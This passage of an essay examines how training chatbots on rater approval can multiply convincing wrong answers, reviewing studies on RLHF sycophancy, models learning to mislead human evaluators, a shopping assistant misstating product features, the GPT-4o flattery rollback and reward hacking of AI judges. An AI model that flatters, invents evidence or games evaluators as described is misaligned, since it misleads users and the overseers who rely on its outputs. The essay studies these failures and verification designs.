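1. The chatbot writes two responses. One says only "Marsh Wren". The other says "House Wren" and describes a small brown wren with a short, raised tail.
2. A rater who knows little about birds reads both and can't tell which name is right.
3. The rater prefers the second response because it gives a reason.
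4. Developers use many such preferences to train a reward model, which scores any response by how much raters would probably like it.
5. Developers adjust the chatbot so that it writes high-scoring responses more often.

None of these steps compares the name with a field guide.

### What a 60 percent preference does

Suppose raters prefer the convincing wrong answer to the plain right one 60 percent of the time. Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which links scores to preferences:

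P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

To match a 60 percent preference, the wrong answer's score has to be about 0.41 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 60/40. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the result of ideal training on such scores:

new probability of a response = old probability × e^(β × score) ÷ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

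Here β (beta) is the strength of the training, or how far developers let the chatbot move from its old behavior to get higher scores. In this example, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5 if β is 1, and by 1.5 to the power of β in general. If the chatbot gave the wrong answer 20 percent of the time before training, the results are:

| Training strength (β) | Wrong answers if 60% of raters prefer the wrong one | Wrong answers if 60% of raters prefer the right one |
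|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 66% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

Training on users' approval pushes a chatbot toward the answer most raters prefer, and even a small majority can have a large effect. If 60 percent of raters prefer the wrong answer, strong training can produce a chatbot that is wrong 94 percent of the time.

This comparison favors the wrong answer because only the wrong one has an explanation. Suppose instead that 80 percent of the chatbot's answers are right, and that half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones have a convincing explanation. Raters prefer an answer with a convincing explanation to one without it 60 percent of the time, whether or not the answer is right. Training with β at 10 then leaves the error rate at 20 percent, but 98 percent of the wrong answers now have a convincing explanation, which makes them harder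 to notice.

### An early experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported a similar pattern with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. People then judged whether the models' answers were correct, without knowing whether each came from before or after training. The 35 people who judged the reading answers had the passage and three minutes for each answer. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

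The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with each of two reward models. One reward model had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' responses, and the other from people's judgments of arguments about such passages. For programming, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available, because people checking programs tended to write only a few simple tests.

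| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval of all answers | Approval of wrong answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The last column is the acceptance rate on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

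The explanations had changed too. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, they were more consistent. The model invented evidence both before and after, but people found the later inventions, which included made-up statistics, more convincing. One incorrect program passed all four of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the full set.

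### A failed replication

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found serious problems in the experiment's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the machine learning conference ICLR. During training, the software cut the passages so short that the reading model could not have worked out the answer to about 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward models did not receive the passage at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it.

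Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, though it had done so in their rerun of the original setup, so the original result may also depend on other details. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation, so their results don't show how often people would have approved the new model's wrong answers.

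In another version of the post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that shortening texts is common in practice, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long sources. This reasonably describes a beginner rating an AI's identification of a wren, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer. The reading results mainly show what happens when a model can't find the right answer and is rewarded for sounding right.

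The programming result has held up better. The software also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the effect there. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but question how often standard training, which relies on paid raters rather than users, leads a model to act on that incentive.

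### Training for satisfied customers

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested small Llama models that had been trained in earlier work for immediate user satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants. Customers could see only the price of each product, so they relied on the assistant to learn whether a product had the feature they wanted.

When the assistant had no information about the feature, it told customers that the product had the feature in 20.9 percent of cases before training and 84.5 percent afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. Satisfaction also rose. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it could still tell which features were present, but its statements to customers depended less on this.

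The training also increased "paltering", or using true statements to mislead. Paltering became nearly twice as harmful to customers' decisions, and more harmful than unsupported claims. "A small brown wren with a short, raised tail" misleads in the same way when it accompanies the wrong answer "House Wren". However, the assistants made claims about products rather than explaining wrong answers, and the models are far weaker than current ones.

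### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, days after releasing it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the problem.

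OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the account doesn't show how much of the problem the ratings caused. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said more generally that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The case is good evidence that optimizing for approval can make a widely used chatbot more flattering than its developers intended. It is much weaker evidence about false explanations, because a chatbot can praise a user's bad plan without making any factual claim. OpenAI also did not report whether the updated model gave more wrong answers, or whether people found its explanations of those answers more convincing.

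Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the model and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage, all of which seemed good. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Testing a model on users' approval after training it on that approval has the same weakness as testing a bird app on labels its users have confirmed.

### Errors that raters can see

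Ratings also correct mistakes. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A birder who recognizes a Marsh Wren will reject "House Wren" however good the explanation is. If most raters do the same, training makes the wrong answer rarer.

Training on users' approval can remove obvious errors while multiplying convincing ones. Suppose 60 percent of a chatbot's answers are right, 20 percent are obviously wrong and 20 percent are convincingly wrong. Raters prefer an obviously wrong answer to a right one only 1 percent of the time, but a convincingly wrong one 60 percent of the time. With β, the strength of the push toward answers raters prefer, at 1, the obvious errors almost disappear and the error rate falls from 40 to 33 percent. Developers who stopped there would have a better chatbot than they started with. With β at 2, the error rate rises to 43 percent because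 the convincing errors have multiplied, and with β at 5 it reaches 72 percent.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it. For each factual question in which the user expressed a mistaken belief, they scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The responses that agreed scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers suspect that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT users do, but they have not tested this.

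### Replacing approval with a check

If raters can't recognize a wrong answer, developers could use an AI judge instead, but explanations influence AI judges too. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images. Without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4 percent of wrong answers on average. With a plain explanation, they rejected only 29.7 percent, even though they could see the image. They also rejected fewer right answers, so they had mostly become more willing to accept any answer. Deliberately persuasive explanations had no more effect than plain ones. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

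A judge does better when a critic helps it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judging its written solutions. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, while its reward kept rising because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic pointed out flaws to the judge, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level for much longer. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because in early trials it wrote long criticisms that persuaded the judge to reject almost every solution.

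Rewarding the model for matching an answer key worked best, with a peak of 77.3 percent. Many questions people ask chatbots have no answer key, but experts can often create one for identification questions, for example by naming the birds in a set of photos. Developers can then reward the chatbot for giving the same names, whether or not a beginner would have liked its responses.

This corrects the name but may not correct the explanation. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models only for correct answers, accuracy improved and people approved far fewer wrong answers than they did after training on the imperfect rewards. But the reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing and often left people unsure, because the training had not rewarded good explanations.

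### Rewarding explanations for better decisions

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations trained on people's preferences with explanations trained to help people decide correctly. The task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a short online post. The explanations listed features to look for but gave no verdict.

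For the preference version, the researchers collected 18,891 choices between pairs of explanations. For the other version, they collected about 21,000 decisions from people who had read a post and an explanation, and used those decisions to train a model that predicts how people will judge a post after reading a given explanation. They then rewarded explanations that made a correct judgment more likely.

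In the final test, 1,277 people made 14,789 judgments. Those who saw only the post were right 50.2 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Explanations trained on decisions raised accuracy to 63.8 percent. None of the five alternatives, including the preference-trained explanations, got above 55.2 percent.

The main difference was on posts written by an AI. One such post said its writer was "pumped but pretty nervous too" about a new job. An explanation could point to the informal emotion, which seems human, or to the balanced contrast, which is more typical of an AI. Explanations trained on decisions pointed to AI-like features in 81.4 percent of the AI-written posts, while the alternatives did so in fewer than 40 percent. With the preference-trained explanations, people recognized these posts about as poorly as they did with no explanation, so people's preferences had not selected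 for explanations that helped them.

The experiment's explanations came without an answer, so it doesn't show whether preference training would make people accept more wrong answers. The better method also requires the right answers during training. To use it for wrens, developers would need photos that experts had already identified and thousands of decisions by people who had read an explanation and then named the bird.

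## Explanations that users can check

When someone photographs a wren on a walk, no expert has already identified it, so the user has to catch any mistake. An explanation helps the user do this if checking it is easier than identifying the bird unaided, and if the check fails when the name is wrong. An explanation based on the missing white eyebrow meets both conditions, while one based on the short, raised tail is just as quick to check but also fits a Marsh Wren.

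### When checking is easier than identifying

Suppose it takes a user five minutes to identify a wren with a field guide and one minute to check the app's explanation. If the app is right 80 percent of the time and the check always works, the user spends one minute on every bird and another five on the 20 percent that fail, an average of two minutes. In general, checking first saves effort if:

cost of checking < P(right) × cost of identifying the bird unaided

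Here, a check is worth making if it takes less than four minutes. If the app were right only 20 percent of the time, the limit would be one minute.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Their standard is "complementary performance", in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. If people can always tell when the AI is right, and otherwise rely on their own judgment, then:

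team accuracy = AI accuracy + (1 − AI accuracy) × person's own accuracy

In the experiment by Morrison and colleagues, the AI was right about half the birds, and experts who saw example photos named 46 percent correctly on their own. Perfect checking would have raised their accuracy to about 73 percent, but they reached only 55 percent. Non-experts would have reached about 54 percent instead of 43. (The formula assumes that people do equally well on the birds the AI gets wrong, which are probably harder.)

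Fok and Weld illustrate their argument with a maze. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, tracing the line is much faster than searching for a route. They cite an experiment with mazes by Vasconcelos and colleagues as evidence that an explanation can help by reducing the effort of checking, even if it doesn't settle the matter completely. Tracing the path can confirm that there is a way out, but a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is none.

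Suppose the maze has three exits and the user wants to know which is nearest. Fok and Weld predict that drawing only the path to the AI's chosen exit would not help, because the user would still have to find the other two paths, whereas drawing all three would help. They did not test this, but it would fit the success of Forestly, the mushroom app that showed a photo for every species on its list.

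Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations in 24 of these did not let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of those 24, people working with the AI did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In the other three they did, but they also did so without explanations. In all five results where the explanations did allow verification, people working with the AI outperformed both.

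The split has no exceptions, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. Four of the five successes involved answering questions and the fifth was the maze experiment, so none involved identifying something in a photo.

They also argue that an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to help with a single decision. A sentence about the bird's eyebrow can show that the name is wrong even if the classifier never used the eyebrow, because the user can compare the sentence with the bird. This only works if the user knows what a bird's eyebrow is.

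### Showing the evidence

An AI can show the material it used instead of arguing for its answer. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues gave 208 people eight claims each, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI labeled each claim true or false, gave its certainty as a percentage, and got about half of them wrong. Participants could open two documents on the same screen, then chose to use the AI's verdict or to "do more research". Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation, either of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

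| Written explanation | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Participants followed wrong advice far less often than in most of the earlier experiments. But they could all open the documents, so the study can't show how much the documents helped. Rejecting the AI's verdict was also easy, because participants only had to ask for more research, not give a different answer.

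Written explanations made people less likely to read all the evidence, but did not significantly change how often they followed the AI. Warren and colleagues take the second result as a sign that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people have evidence. But the study doesn't rule out a modest effect. People followed wrong advice 4 percentage points more often with an explanation of the verdict than with no explanation, which is close to the increase Kim and colleagues found with factual questions.

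All but three participants opened at least one document. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the sources were links to other websites, people clicked on at least one only 22 to 28 percent of the time. Having the documents on the same screen probably made checking easier, although fact-checking may also have seemed more serious than answering trivia.

Evidence can make the AI's answer unnecessary. In early trials, people focused on the documents and often ignored the AI, because the documents were enough to judge the claim. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit. A bird app that showed a whole field guide page would have the same problem, since reading the page could take as long as identifying the bird without the app.

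People who trusted the AI more also reported using the evidence less, though the correlation was weak (−0.29). This suggests that the users most at risk of overtrust may be the least likely to check.

### Linking a claim to its data

Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that analyzes how people use a shopping website. If it reports that 31.3 percent of South African mobile users abandoned their carts, a user can point to the number and see that it is the 67.3 percent who put something in a cart minus the 36 percent who reached the checkout.

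In one experiment, 90 people rated ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the claims were wrong. One, for example, gave a ratio as "over 2,000" when the data showed 1,844. The average ratings were:

| Shown with the claim | Right claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Computer code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Steps and results of the calculation | 2.79 | −2.17 |

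The strong result in the last row can't be credited to links to data alone, because the software had also marked every error in red. It could do this only because the errors were already known. A bird app can't mark its wrong names this way, because it needs users to find them.

The code is a fairer test because nobody had marked the errors in it. More than half of the people who saw it were beginners at coding or had never coded. Even so, the group as a whole rated correct claims higher and wrong claims lower than people who saw only the claims, perhaps because they could compare a number in the claim with one in the output. Their average rating for wrong claims was still close to neutral, so they probably missed many errors.

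Law and colleagues measured how accurate people thought the claims were, but not how they would have acted on them. The study also displayed the calculation beside each claim, whereas chatbot users would have to choose to open it. People who saw the marked errors rated the chatbot as less reliable overall than people who saw the code did (0.77 compared with 1.80), and their doubt was justified because four of its ten claims were wrong.

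### Telling users where the AI tends to fail

Few people will check every answer, so it helps to know which ones to check. Suppose an app identifies the birds in 100 photos and gets ten wrong. Eight of the errors are among the 20 photos of species that are easy to confuse. At a minute per check, a user would need 100 minutes to find all ten errors but only 20 to find those eight.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested warnings of this kind with 225 people, divided among three tasks. In the bird task, participants sorted 30 photos into ten species. One group worked alone, and another saw a simulated AI's answers. A third group saw the answers and, on photos from two easily confused pairs of species, a warning of how often the AI mixed them up. The AI correctly identified 19 of the 20 other photos, but only two of five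 photos of Cactus and House Wrens and one of five photos of Red-bellied and Red-headed Woodpeckers.

People who saw only the AI's answers identified the woodpeckers less accurately than people working alone, and the warnings removed this disadvantage. The groups did not differ significantly on the wrens. Over all 30 photos, people who saw warnings did better than people without the AI, but not significantly better than people who saw only its answers. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

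Participants could have identified most of the woodpeckers correctly by choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. The same strategy would have worked in another task, judging whether hotel reviews were fake, but there the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews they covered. Without the AI's help, people had much more trouble judging reviews than identifying woodpeckers. The warnings may therefore have helped with woodpeckers because people could tell the two species apart once they knew they had to look.

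If so, a warning about wrens would be more useful if it also named the mark to look for: "This app often mistakes Marsh Wrens for House Wrens. Check for a bold white eyebrow." Cabrera and colleagues recommend that warnings tell people how to correct the AI as well as when to doubt it. They advise developers to keep warnings short and limit them to common or serious errors, because people start to ignore constant alerts. These recommendations come from earlier research, and the experiment did not compare kinds of warning.

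The warnings did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI or wanted to use it again. This is encouraging for developers who worry that admitting weaknesses would drive users away. To write such warnings, developers first need to find the weaknesses by testing the app on photos that have been reliably identified.

### Asking for the user's answer first

In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that software could reduce overreliance through "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an AI's advice. For example, the software can require users to give their own answer before it shows them the AI's.

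Later experiments show that explanations can still persuade people who answer before seeing the AI's advice. Everyone answered first in the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues and the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, yet similar photos and written reasoning still led people to follow the AI more. Because neither experiment had a comparison group that didn't answer first, they can't show whether such a group would have accepted wrong advice more often.

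Before it shows a name, an app could ask what the user can see, such as whether the bird has a white eyebrow. Beginners could answer without knowing any species, and they might then notice if the named species didn't match what they saw.

Miller proposed another approach in 2023, "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against several answers without recommending one. For the wren, an app could show both species and point out the eyebrow. Fok and Weld suggest that this could keep people from fixing on the first answer they see, but they report no experiment testing this. The closest supporting evidence comes from Shu and colleagues, whose explanations helped people without giving a verdict.

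### What checking costs

According to Fok and Weld, cognitive forcing can increase accuracy, but it can also slow users down, require more effort or leave them less satisfied. Explanations that users can question or explore also take more time. A birder who has to answer a question before every identification may switch to an app without that step.

The newer experiments provide little evidence about these burdens. Cabrera and colleagues recorded how long people spent on each photo but could not use the times, because online workers often take breaks. Warren's and Law's teams report only average session lengths, about 30 minutes in the fact-checking study and 24 in the data study. Paid participants are also unlikely to stop using a design because it annoys them.

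Careful users also reject some correct answers. In the fact-checking study, people declined to use 27 percent of the AI's correct verdicts. Seeing the matched bird parts that Nguyen and colleagues tested made people accept fewer correct names as well as fewer wrong ones. Fok and Weld point out that an explanation that gives a bad reason for a correct answer saves no time even if the user doesn't reject the answer, because the user still has to solve the problem from scratch.

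Whether it is worth rejecting some correct identifications to avoid errors depends on the decision. Someone who wants to eat a mushroom should reject many correct identifications to avoid one dangerous error. For a casual birdwatcher, a wrong name may matter less than the effort of checking every sparrow, though it could do more harm in a database.

### iNaturalist's summaries and tips

iNaturalist has spent over a year looking for a way to explain identifications to its users, beginning with the $1.5 million Google.org grant in June 2025. Besides the risk of misinformation, Scientific American reports, users objected to generative AI's consumption of energy and water, and some feared that the tool would devalue taxonomists' work. iNaturalist apologized for communicating badly and promised to drop the tool if it was unhelpful or harmed data quality. A post in the iNaturalist Forum's *What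 is this* thread assured users that Google.org expected nothing in return except that iNaturalist explore the technology.

For the demonstration that December, iNaturalist started with almost 1.27 million remarks and comments by 32 people. It removed the shortest ones and those on records without a species name, then kept only species with at least 50 remarks from at least three people. That left about 44,000 remarks on 173 species. The demonstration covered 150 of these species, and each summary linked to the original remarks.

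The links let users check whether a summary matched its sources, but not whether a name fits a photo. In a post on iNaturalist's forum, one user describes learning from the demonstration to look for two converging lines behind the head of a lady beetle, *Hippodamia convergens*, then using the tip to identify other people's records. They later found that two related species can have the same lines. The original remarks had compared the beetle with a different genus, so the tip excluded those beetles but not its closest relatives. The user probably made few mistakes, because the other two species are over 100 times rarer, but a true explanation could lead users to add wrong labels to a database in this way.

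Other users found similar problems. One summary distinguished monarch butterfly eggs from drops of plant sap by the eggs' pointed shape and fine ridges, which many other butterfly eggs share. The staff member who had mostly described Californian garter snakes voted against the summary based on his remarks and suggested adding location filters.

An iNaturalist forum user who knew two very similar plants, both spurges, wrote that the AI had picked the right features in the right order but seemed "a bit over confident". It had left out the hesitation in the original remarks, which showed how hard the plants are to tell apart. Before the demonstration opened, a critic had warned that language models handle uncertainty badly and that, for obscure species, the tool would end up "reinforcing existing feedback loops". Nobody has tested that prediction.

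The project also had supporters, some of whom said they had wanted such a tool, while others thought critics were judging an early mock-up too harshly. Useful advice is scattered across millions of records, and several contributors expected to write better remarks if more people would read them. One user hoped the tool would discourage people from blindly choosing the computer's first suggestion. Many critics, too, liked having the original remarks in one place. They objected mainly to the accompanying summary, which they thought added errors or length without making the advice clearer.

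iNaturalist moved in that direction. In early 2026, a staff member wrote in the iNaturalist Forum's *Is the iNat directorship taking iNat in the right direction* thread that the next step would be a search system for existing remarks, "without summarizing or altering what identifiers have shared". iNaturalist's *New search and sort tool for identifying* announced the result, called Identification Tips, and by June it was in use. One user replying to iNaturalist's updates for June 2026 called it a "fantastic resource".

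Each species page now has a tab where users can search the remarks people wrote when identifying that species. They can nominate helpful remarks as tips and vote on them. AI doesn't write or select the tips, although staff may later use it to help sort them. According to iNaturalist's *How to use Identification Tips*, voters need an account at least 30 days old and either 50 observations or 100 identifications for other people. Newer users see only tips with more votes for than against. Every tip links to its original record, so readers can see the photo it describes.

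Tips written by people can keep the uncertainty that the summaries lost, but votes measure only whether people find a tip helpful, not whether it leads them to the right name. A convincing tip that applies in only one region could still collect votes. Users also complained that they could nominate only remarks attached to an identification, since iNaturalist wanted every tip clearly linked to one. The best explanations often come later, when an observer asks why the organism isn't some other species and the identifier replies in a separate comment. These replies give the direct comparison between two species that a person needs to check a name.

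The tips appear on a species' page, not beside the computer's suggestion. If the computer identified a Marsh Wren as a "House Wren", the user would have to open the House Wren page, find a tip that mentions the eyebrow, and look at the photo again. iNaturalist's announcements of the demonstration and the tips don't report how many people do this, or whether either tool made identifications more accurate.
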